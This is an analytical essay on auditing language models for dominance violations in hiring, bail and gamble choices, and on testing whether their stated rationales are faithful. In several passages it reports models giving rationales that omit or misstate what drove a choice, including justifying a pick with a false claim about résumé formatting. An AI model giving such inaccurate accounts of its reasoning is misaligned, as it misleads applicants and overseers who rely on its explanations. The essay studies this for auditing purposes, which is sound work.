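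Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average accuracy of 96%. No model met the paper's 95% benchmark at k = 1. At k = 2, only Claude Sonnet 4 met it on both sets of résumés, and at k = 3, five of the nine models did.

Accuracy is a poor guide to dominance violations here. At k = 1, Llama 3.3 70B was right less than half the time, but nearly all its failures were abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate overall, yet it picked the weaker candidate about nine times as often. The best models rarely picked the weaker candidate. GPT-5's rate amounts to about eight of 1,202 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4's to about four.

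The results for nurse practitioners were similar. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger nurse in 93% of pairs, abstained in 5%, and chose the weaker nurse in about 2%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker nurse in about 10% of pairs, and the other seven models did so in between 1% and 3%. With real software engineers' résumés from Reddit, edited in the same way, accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average than with the synthetic ones. Abstentions were ten points higher, so the models were no more likely to choose the weaker candidate.

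### What one call per pair leaves open

Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of the two résumés and told the models not to favour the first candidate. Random order prevents position bias from consistently helping the weaker candidates, but it doesn't show what a model would have chosen if a given pair had been reversed. They don't report repeat calls on any pair or the temperature they used. Any one of GPT-5's eight or so wrong choices could therefore be sampling noise, an effect of position on a close pair, or a stable preference.

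Retesting would be cheap. Twenty calls in each order on eight pairs is 320 calls.

Flaws in the files could also explain some of the wrong choices. The manual check found errors in four of 80 pairs, which implies a flaw rate of about 5%. That is higher than the estimated violation rate of every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Some differences were also easy to miss. Average accuracy was 66% when the added or removed qualification appeared only in the résumé's summary, compared with 83% when it appeared in the body.

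A few pairs were arguably not dominance pairs. In one pair, seven of eight models abstained although only one candidate listed a degree. The job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a recruiter could reasonably have judged the candidates equal.

Llama 3.1 8B made too many wrong choices for flawed files to be the main cause. On software engineering jobs, it chose the weaker candidate in about 14% of pairs and abstained on only 18% of pairs in which the candidates were equally qualified. A model that rarely abstains will turn many near-ties into wrong choices. Two rephrasings of the prompt raised its violation rate to about 29% and 23%. All three rates are well below 50%, the most that noise and position can produce together when the two orders appear equally often. Noise and position could therefore explain the errors without a rule that favours weaker candidates,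 though such a rule could still apply to some pairs.

If different models fail on the same pairs, independent slips become a less likely explanation. Castleman and colleagues report that when models could not abstain, the errors of the three strongest agreed more than 75% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. This figure is hard to interpret because, with two options and one right answer, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so their shared errors should agree 100% of the time.

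### Scoring each résumé separately

Chen and Xiao had each candidate scored separately, so the order of the candidates cannot explain their results. Their profiles cover 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates in each. They checked whether the stronger candidate in each pair scored higher, and how often the result for a pair changed when both résumés presented the same facts in a different style.

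| Model | Correct order | Results that changed with style | Changes that noise alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64.4% | 41.4% | 46% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | 49% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the reversal formula, 2p(1 − p), to each model's accuracy, as if every comparison were an independent draw with the same chance of being right. Noise would produce fewer changes if some pairs were easier than others, so these figures are upper limits on what noise would produce. Every observed rate is below its limit, and Chen and Xiao report no control in which a model scored the same text twice, so the total number of changes doesn't show that style had any effect.

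The breakdown by style is better evidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, simulated layout damage changed 47% of results, AI-polished prose 40%, paragraphs in place of bullet points 38%, and added wordiness 25%, each over about 250 comparisons. If noise were the only cause, the four rates should be close together. The highest and lowest differ by 22 points, far more than chance would produce, so style probably did change some of this model's decisions.

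A changed result is not necessarily a dominance violation, because it may replace a wrong order with a right one, or a win with a tie. Three of the 15 pairs in each occupation also deliberately match candidates of the same standard, so even slight noise can change their results.

The accuracy figures count ties as failures, so Llama-3.1-8B's 21.9% failure rate is an upper limit on how often it scored the weaker candidate higher. The pairs may also fall short of strict dominance. The stronger profiles have more evidence overall, across skills, years and achievements, but the paper doesn't state that they match or beat the weaker ones on every criterion.

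Prompt format alone could make a model appear to prefer weaker candidates. Gemma-2-2B ordered only 28.7% of pairs correctly with plain-text prompts, but 57.6% with the chat format it was trained to use.

Two simple programs that match words in the résumé to the job's requirements ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, but only 4% to 5% of their results changed with style. They involve no sampling, so they would repeat the same failures every time, which is why low variation is not evidence of good judgment.

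### Six ways of asking about the same résumés

Roy and colleagues adapted the résumé-editing method of Castleman and colleagues and added the repeat calls. In their Study 1, each of 14 jobs in India had 15 résumés, or 210 in all: a baseline, seven versions with required qualifications removed, and seven with preferred qualifications added. Four open-weight models judged them in six formats:

| Format | What the model returns |
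|---|---|
| Binary | Shortlist or reject |
| Ordinal | Suitability from 1 to 5 |
| Scalar | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | Whether evidence of each qualification is present, absent or unclear |
| Pairwise | The stronger of two candidates, or a tie |
| Listwise | A ranking of four candidates |

The audit used 20 calls per résumé at temperature zero. Repeated calls at this setting mainly capture numerical variation on the server, so they don't show how often a model would err at the higher temperatures many systems use.

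The 0-to-100 scores responded best to qualifications. This table counts the jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average score moved in the right direction from the baseline:

| Model | One removed | Three removed | One added | Three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 11 | 14 | 8 | 9 |

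In the remaining jobs, the average stayed level or moved the wrong way. Only the second is a dominance violation, and the table doesn't separate the two.

Some of the fitted effects for two of the jobs had the wrong sign. For a backend engineer, removing evidence of automated testing, a required skill, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 1.96 points and Nemotron-3-Ultra's by 0.68. For a hospital operations manager, adding experience with a hospital information system lowered MiniMax-M3's score by 1.82 points. These effects combine many calls, so a single error can't explain them. But the researchers report no error margins, and with six edits, four models and 14 jobs, some small effects would have the wrong sign by chance.

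Every model's binary decisions responded less often than its scores did, though the models differed widely. After one required qualification was removed, GPT-OSS-120B shortlisted less often in ten of the 14 jobs, and Nemotron-3-Ultra in none. MiniMax-M3 gave one backend engineer an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 after three removals and rose to 81.2 after three additions, but it shortlisted every version every time. Its decisions were insensitive to these changes but did not violate dominance, because a stronger and a weaker candidate can fall on the same side of a pass mark.

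The rubric results suggest that some failures occur because the model doesn't notice that a qualification was removed, and so can't lower its score for the removal. When the researchers asked about each qualification directly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

Human experts did not always see the intended difference either. Fifteen experts compared baselines with versions that added or removed one qualification, with the edited text highlighted. Their judgments matched the intended order 79.6% of the time, and the rest favoured the other version or rated the two equal. This supports the intended order, but the pairs are too subtle to set an error floor.

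As described earlier, stronger résumés gained an advantage from coming later. This happened in both the pairwise and listwise formats. Since the same résumés appeared in every order, differences between them can't explain the effect. The result establishes position bias, but it doesn't identify any pair for which a model preferred the weaker candidate in both orders.

### Bail decisions and a worse criminal record

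An older experiment by Fluri and colleagues found a possible violation, though it used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They took the records of 1,560 suspects from data collected by the news organisation ProPublica. For each suspect, they wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, either by switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of earlier crimes. The model answered "yes", "no" or "undecided" when asked about bail.

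At temperature zero, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one in 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%. It saw one record at a time, so the order of options could not have caused these reversals. They could have come from a stable rule or from random variation, since OpenAI's models could give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero.

The paper controls for randomness only in a different task, forecasting events. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for probabilities, using four phrasings of each of 104 questions, and counted a "strong" violation when the highest and lowest answers differed by more than 0.2. About 30% of the questions produced strong violations, compared with 6% when the researchers repeated one phrasing four times word for word. They concluded that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

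This percentage can't be applied to the bail decisions. Each forecast was the median of three calls, which removes much of the noise in a single answer. A forecast can also move from 0.48 to 0.52 without coming near a strong violation, but an equally small shift can reverse a bail decision if the model is almost undecided. In the same paper, for example, rewording a randomly chosen fact reversed a smaller legal model's decision only when its original prediction was close to 50%.

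The measured violation rate also depends on the number of altered records per suspect. Suppose that five of a suspect's ten altered records were worse than the original, and that the model had a 1% chance of granting bail by mistake on each of those five. Mistakes alone would then produce at least one violation for 4.9% of the suspects who had been denied bail.

The bail answers may also have varied less than the forecasts because, as Fluri and colleagues suggest, the model could more easily apply a simple rule to records with only a few features. If so, randomness would explain even less than a fifth of the reversals. Resubmitting the same original and altered records would have shown how much of the 5% was noise.

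### Portfolios and gambles

Options described by two numbers are much harder to misread than résumés. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a test that used such options, asking models to choose between investment portfolios based on their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. In the dominance questions, one portfolio had the higher expected return and the lower risk. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered with a single letter at temperature 1, and every pair appeared in both orders.

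For the seven open models, the researchers read the scores of the two answer letters directly, using 340 dominance pairs. For the five closed models, they estimated the letters' probabilities, mostly from repeated calls. They then averaged the log-odds over the two orders to cancel the effect of position. The average favoured the dominant portfolio on every pair for all twelve models.

In the terms used here, the margin was always positive, which rules out a stable preference for the dominated portfolio on any of these pairs. By the 3/n rule, this also suggests that each open model would have a negative margin on fewer than about 1% of similar pairs. The models may still have chosen the dominated portfolio in some calls. A model with a margin of 0.1 would pass the test but choose wrongly in 47.5% of calls at temperature 1.

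When the two portfolios were identical, position had a very large effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave almost all their probability to one of the two letters. Llama 3.1 8B was closer to even, at roughly 58% to 42%. A model can therefore depend almost entirely on position in a tie and still choose the dominant option when there is one.

A dominated portfolio could also affect a choice without being chosen. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others shifted the odds between the original two. The shift was largest for Gemma 4, at about 2.7 in log-odds, and smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, at about 0.2. A test that shows only pairs would not detect this effect. If models treat job applicants in the same way, adding an obviously weak nurse to a shortlist could change which of two strong nurses is chosen.

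A preregistered experiment from 2026, published as a forum post, tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 harder pairs of gambles, in which the safer one paid less, and eight dominance checks, in which one gamble was simply better. The models chose between the gambles in some calls and set a selling price for each gamble in others. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten samples per cell, this came to 25,920 calls. The display order was exactly balanced.

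The experiment measured how often choices and prices disagreed. Let p be the share of calls in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and q the chance that it puts the higher price on that gamble:

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

In the main format, where a higher probability meant a lower payoff, inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. It was low on the dominance checks. Shubatt and Yang's work on people would predict this pattern, with errors least common when there is no trade-off to make.

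Random answers can inflate the measure, since a model that chooses and prices at random scores 50%. But disagreement can't be lower than the difference between p and q, and this minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. Most of the inconsistency on the harder pairs was therefore not noise. The models tended to choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people did in experiments in the 1970s.

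The low inconsistency figure shows that choices and prices usually agreed, and so that random errors were rare on these pairs. It does not measure the rate of dominance violations, because a model that always chose the dominated gamble and always gave it the higher price would have an inconsistency of zero.

### How the designs compare

| Test | Repeat calls | Both orders | Error floor | Rationale collected |
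|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castleman and colleagues | None reported | No, one random order per pair | No | Yes, one or two sentences |
| Chen and Xiao | None reported | Not needed, separate scores | No | No |
| Roy and colleagues, Study 1 | 20 per résumé at temperature zero | Yes | No | Only labels for each qualification |
| Fluri and colleagues, bail | No repeat control | Not needed, separate decisions | No | No |
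| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Yes, or probabilities read directly | Yes | No | No |
| Gamble experiment | 10 per cell | Yes, balanced | No | None reported |

No test has all four features, and none measured an error floor on separate pairs where the better option was obvious, though some came close. The résumés that differed by three qualifications could serve as controls for those that differed by one. The gamble experiment used its dominance checks to show that the models could compare gambles at all.

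In the table, recent models show no sign of a stable preference for the dominated option when the options consist of a few numbers and the researchers account for position. The table also supports the finding that order affects choices, because the choices in Roy and colleagues' audit changed when the same résumés appeared in a different order.

The published tests don't support the claim that any of the models tested systematically prefers weaker candidates. The tests that repeated each comparison and presented the options in both orders didn't collect free-text rationales, and the one that collected them for choices between candidates made only one call per pair. Researchers therefore can't yet compare a confirmed violation from these studies with the reasons the model gave. The studies also don't cover the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

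The best evidence of a genuine violation is probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro's higher score for the backend engineer without testing experience, because the model scored each résumé separately and over repeated calls. To confirm the violation, an auditor would need an error margin for the 1.96 points, evidence that the model had noticed the missing skill, and the same result with other engineers' résumés.

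## When a systematic violation shows that the stated reasons are unfaithful

Suppose a model picks the weaker nurse, B, over the stronger nurse, A, in 18 of 20 calls when B comes first and in 17 of 20 when B comes second. Each time, it explains that it weighed experience, certificates and references and found B better. If that rationale is accurate, the model uses only these three criteria and counts more of each as better. The proof about weighted sums showed that any such rule ranks A at least as high as B. Random error and position bias can't explain these results, because they can't push B above 50% in both orders. So either the model misread the files or its rationale misdescribes how it decided.

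A lower violation rate doesn't show that the stated reasons are unfaithful, even if it is well above the error floor, because a model that follows its stated criteria can produce that rate through random error alone.

A rationale can be unfaithful because it leaves something out, even if everything in it is true, so calling it unfaithful doesn't imply that the model is lying.

### Four rival explanations

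Before concluding that the rationale is unfaithful, the auditor should rule out four other explanations.

| Rival explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated but sincere criterion | The model treats A as overqualified and would list this if asked | Ask for all the criteria before showing the files |
| A criterion where more is not better | Long experience counts against an applicant | Change one attribute at a time |
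| A pair that is not dominated as the model understands it | B's only certificate is the one this ward needs | Compare the rationales from repeated calls |
| A misread fact | The model credits B with A's certificates | Ask the model to restate the facts |

An employer may fear that an overqualified nurse will soon leave. The auditor can check whether the model applies such a criterion by describing the job in a fresh context and asking for every criterion that matters and whether more of each is better. If the model lists the risk of leaving, A no longer dominates B by the model's criteria, so the choice was not a dominance violation, although the original rationale was incomplete.

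Such lists are only moderately reliable. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed hidden weights, then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights.

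*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why the fine-tuned models' reports of their hidden weights aren't guesswork. The weights were random numbers from −100 to 100, and the reports of models without the fine-tuning had almost no correlation with them. But the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved without observing its own decision. Such a fact can be accurate in general but wrong about a particular choice.

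A model can also make good decisions while misreporting its reasons for them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose correctly but had negative scores for the faithfulness of their reports. A 32-billion-parameter model reached a score of 0.83 late in training, although the training never included reports. The absence of overqualification from a model's list is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

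Changing one attribute at a time tests the model's behaviour directly. Suppose that A's two extra years lower A's log-odds by 1.5, that the extra certificate raises them by 0.5, and that position has no effect:

| Files | Margin | Violation rate at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | −1.0 | 73% |
| B also has six years | 0.5 | 38% |
| B also has two certificates | −1.5 | 82% |

A dominates B in all three rows, but the model prefers B only when B has less experience. A rule that penalises a usually favourable attribute can be legitimate. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a very high income, which usually makes a borrower safer but may also come from volatile self-employment. The model's account is accurate if it treats long experience as a drawback and says so, but unfaithful if it cites experience as a strength while penalising it.

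The model's choice may also depend on a difference that the auditor's table leaves out. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to a dominance test. They took designs of machine-learning experiments from published papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, usually changing about 2% of the text, and had models choose the sounder design. Human experts then checked a sample of the pairs. They judged 93% of the pairs that three strong models had all solved to be valid, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. In most of the rejected pairs, the expert thought the change altered the method without clearly making it worse. When a model keeps failing on a pair, the auditor should therefore check whether the pair is valid before attributing the failure to the model.

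Rationales from repeated calls can reveal something the auditor missed. If most of them mention that B's certificate is in wound care and the post is in a wound clinic, the auditor needs a new pair. If the reasons change from call to call while the choice stays the same, they explain less about the choice. The auditor should also check each reason against the files. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes said two candidates were equally qualified and then justified a choice with a false claim, such as better formatting when the résumés were formatted similarly.

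Misreading is also a realistic possibility, since the models Roy and colleagues tested often failed to notice a removed qualification. If a model restates B's file as showing three certificates, its rationale may be faithful even though its decision is wrong, because it applied its stated criteria to the wrong facts. A correct restatement in a separate call doesn't rule out misreading, since the model may still have overlooked the fact while comparing the nurses. The auditor can also ask for the facts just before the choice and see whether the violations stop.

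This second check, restating the facts, also changes the task. When Ebadian and colleagues added critiques of both designs to the prompt, without revealing that one had a planted flaw, two models became more accurate on hard pairs. If restating the facts stops the violations, the model may have misread the files before, or the restatement may have made it compare them more carefully.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

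In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured how often the attribute a model calls most important is the one that drives its choice. Four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, chose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each drug, for example, was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In each answer, the model named an option and the single most important attribute.

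To recover what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression for each model and theme:

log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d is the number of levels by which the first option is ahead on an attribute, β is that attribute's weight, and β × d is its contribution. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts. If a drug is two levels ahead on safety (weight 0.8) and one level ahead on efficacy (weight 1.2), the contributions are 1.6 and 1.2, so safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger weight.

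On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. The models named the attribute that drove their choice in only 61.0% of answers.

The way the study counts matches exaggerates the gap. In about 20% of answers, the model chose a different option from the one the regression predicted. In those answers, the driver supports the option that the model rejected, so the named attribute will rarely match the driver. These cases could account for about half of the mismatches.

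Near-ties between attributes explain some of the remaining mismatches. Freedman and Toni also defined the driver by the model's actual choice. With that definition, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of answers in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Mismatches also occurred in a separate test with six attributes and the same definition, where the named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% of answers for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B.

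The study also measured how reproducible the answers were. Each problem appeared in four versions, with the options and attributes in different orders, and the model answered each version three times. In a second method, the model used a fresh context to score how decisive each attribute was, and the researchers calculated a choice and a main attribute from the scores.

| Answer | Agreement between two answers to the same problem | Most common answer matches the regression |
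|---|---|---|
| Choice, stated directly | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| Attribute, stated directly | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Choice, from scores | 83.8% | 73.8% |
| Attribute, from scores | 68.7% | 56.4% |

The scores were more reproducible than the direct answers but no better at identifying the driver. Comparing rationales across calls can therefore expose unstable reasons, but it can't show that a stable reason is faithful.

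Freedman and Toni then tested which attribute mattered in 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed. They either removed an attribute from both options or set it to medium in both, and recorded how often the choice changed.

| Intervention | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Equalised | 59.6% | 30.6% |

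Some of these changes are probably noise, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time overall. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the columns, because both cover the same cases. In these cases, the regression was better than the model's own report at identifying what would change the choice.

None of the choices in this study violated dominance, because each option was better on at least one attribute. If the model's stated reasons don't match its choices, it probably named the wrong attribute as most important. A confirmed preference for the weaker nurse is stronger evidence against a rationale, because no set of positive weights on the stated criteria can produce it. An auditor could combine the methods by fitting the regression to trade-offs between nurses and checking whether experience has a negative weight.

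### A violation in one order only

A model with a margin of 1 and a boost of 1.5 picks B in 62% of calls when B comes first and in 8% when B comes second. Researchers could treat this difference as a measurement artefact or as evidence that the model's stated reasons omit what decided its choice.

*DIAL* treats order as a separate effect to estimate and remove. Without the boost from order, this model would choose A in 73% of calls, so it does favour the stronger nurse. On this view, the claim that it weighs experience and certificates could accurately describe its preference.

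Averaging a model's choices across both orders loses information that an auditor may need. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* separates the pairs that a model decides the same way in both orders from those decided by position. Position decided about 40% of the pairs it examined. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, it chose its own texts in 63% of all trials but in 83% of the pairs with consistent verdicts. Position decided the other 72% of pairs.

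The opposing view considers each decision individually. Of every 100 calls with B first, 62 choose B, but only 8 would choose B if it were second. At least 54 of those 62 choices therefore depend on the order. If a faithful explanation has to mention any factor that changed the decision, a rationale that cites only B's steady record is unfaithful in most of those 62 calls.

In *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound experiment design in both orders for 43% of pairs and in exactly one order for 47%. Each order was called only once, so some of these reversals were chance. But when models were right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order, which chance alone wouldn't produce. One model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised the same exclusion in the other.

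However, the correct answers usually came with good reasons. Ebadian and colleagues used another model to check 8,781 answers that were right in one order only. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning included the planted flaw and why it mattered. These models could find the flaw and were not just picking the first design and inventing an excuse, yet they chose the flawed design when the order changed.

Position may therefore affect how much weight a true reason receives. If so, the rationale describes a real consideration but doesn't explain why that consideration prevailed. Even when models were right in both orders, several reported less confidence and reasoned longer when the sound design came second.

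Correcting for position is the right way to find out which nurse the model favours, but it doesn't explain why A lost when B was listed first. If a hospital's software always lists B first, its violation rate is 62%, not the 35% average.

### A random violation with a confident rationale

Suppose instead that the model picks B in 2% of calls in both orders, no more often than it errs on the obvious control pairs. In one of those calls, its explanation to the hospital is that B's references and steady record make B clearly the safer choice.

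The model's rule is sound. It chooses A in 98% of calls, so a rare choice of B is no evidence that it misdescribes its usual criteria. But the applicant receives only one sampled choice and its explanation, which in this case presents B as clearly better even though nearly every other call would have chosen A.

Whether the rationale is faithful to this one call depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it. If the reasons came first, the sentence about B's record may have led directly to the choice. In that case, the rationale is accurate about the last step but omits that the model was unlikely to sample that sentence. With an open model, the auditor can replace the sentence with a comparison of the nurses' experience, let the model continue, and see whether the choice changes.

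The model's confidence may not help identify slips. In *Tampered ML*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, including 258 that it got right in only one order. Repeating the call is more informative. At a 2% violation rate, a hospital that made five calls and took the majority would almost never choose B, and it could tell applicants how the five calls split.

### The general rule and the single decision

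The disputes over order and random slips partly come from treating different claims as one.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The rationale misdescribes the model's general rule | B wins more than half the calls in both orders, the pattern recurs across many similar pairs, and no rival explanation fits |
| The rationale for one decision omits what decided it | Changing one factor changes the choice in repeated calls on the same files, and the rationale doesn't mention that factor |
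| The decision was wrong | Correct files and the criteria that the hospital accepts |

Arcuschin and colleagues also required the model to lean the same way across whole groups of questions, because a single pair can't establish a general rule. Even a general pattern doesn't prove what happened in one call, since the auditor can't replay the original draw and can only estimate how likely a factor was to have made the difference. In the example with B first, that probability is at least 87%, or 54 in 62.

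A decision can also be right even when its stated rationale is unfaithful, for example if the model chose B because B speaks the patients' language but said it was because of B's references.

### What a rejected applicant can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues rank evidence by how strongly it supports overturning a decision. They put conflicts with monotonicity at the lowest level, because the error may be in a nearby case rather than the applicant's own.

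They prove this with an invented lender whose model approves anyone with an estimated chance of repaying above 50%. One applicant has a true chance of 60%, but the model's estimate is 80%. Near this applicant, the estimate falls as the true chance rises, which is backwards. Yet the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone nearby.

A model trained on real German credit data behaved in a similarly odd way. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This inconsistency doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

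If the hospital scores each nurse separately, what A can prove depends on the cut-off. Suppose A gets 70, B gets 74, and the cut-off for an interview is 72. At least one decision is wrong, because either A deserved an interview or B didn't, but A can't show which. If the cut-off is 60, both get interviews and both decisions may be right. A has a stronger case if the model compared the two nurses directly for a single post. Once the hospital accepts that its criteria are complete and that more of each is better, choosing B contradicts those criteria.

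Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- **Wrong facts.** The hospital's file shows one certificate for A instead of two, and correcting it changes the decision.
- **Evidence the model never considered.** A has run a similar ward, for example, and this would change the decision.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** If 30% of them would approve an applicant and 70% would reject the same applicant, at least 30% are wrong, whichever answer is right.

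If a model picks A in 70 of 100 repeated calls and B in the other 30, at least 30% of the calls gave the wrong answer.

To collect such evidence, applicants need to see the data the hospital holds about them and try alternative inputs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this right arguably includes both kinds of access, though the regulation gives little detail on what contesting a decision involves.

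### Verdicts for the nursing pair

Suppose that the auditor makes 20 calls in each order, and that whenever the model picks B, it claims to have weighed experience, certificates and references and to have counted more of each as better. These invented results would lead to different verdicts:

| Choices of B (B first, B second) | Result of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | The rate matches the error floor | A slip, which is no evidence against the stated rule |
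| 12, 2 | No rationale mentions the order | Position decided most choices of B when B came first, and the rationales omit it |
| 18, 17 | Asked in advance, the model lists the risk that an overqualified nurse will leave | An unstated but sincere criterion, so the rationale is incomplete and A does not dominate |
| 18, 17 | Asked in advance, the model states that over five years' experience is a drawback, and giving B six years ends the preference for B | More is not better for this criterion, so the rationale is wrong about experience but A does not dominate |
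| 18, 17 | 31 of the 35 rationales for B add that B's certificate is the one this ward needs | The pair is not dominated as the model understands it, and the auditor needs a new one |
| 18, 17 | The model credits B with three certificates, and correcting this reduces the choices of B to 1 and 0 | A misread fact, and the rationale may be faithful |
| 18, 17 | The model restates the facts correctly and lists only the three criteria, with more of each as better, but giving B six years reduces the choices of B to 2 and 1 | The rationale is unfaithful, because experience counts against A |

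In the last row, the auditor has also found the likely cause. If no single change had made the model choose B less often, the rationale would still be unfaithful, but the cause would remain unknown. Either way, the finding applies only to these two files. To claim that the model penalises experience in general, the auditor would have to find the same pattern in many other pairs of nurses.
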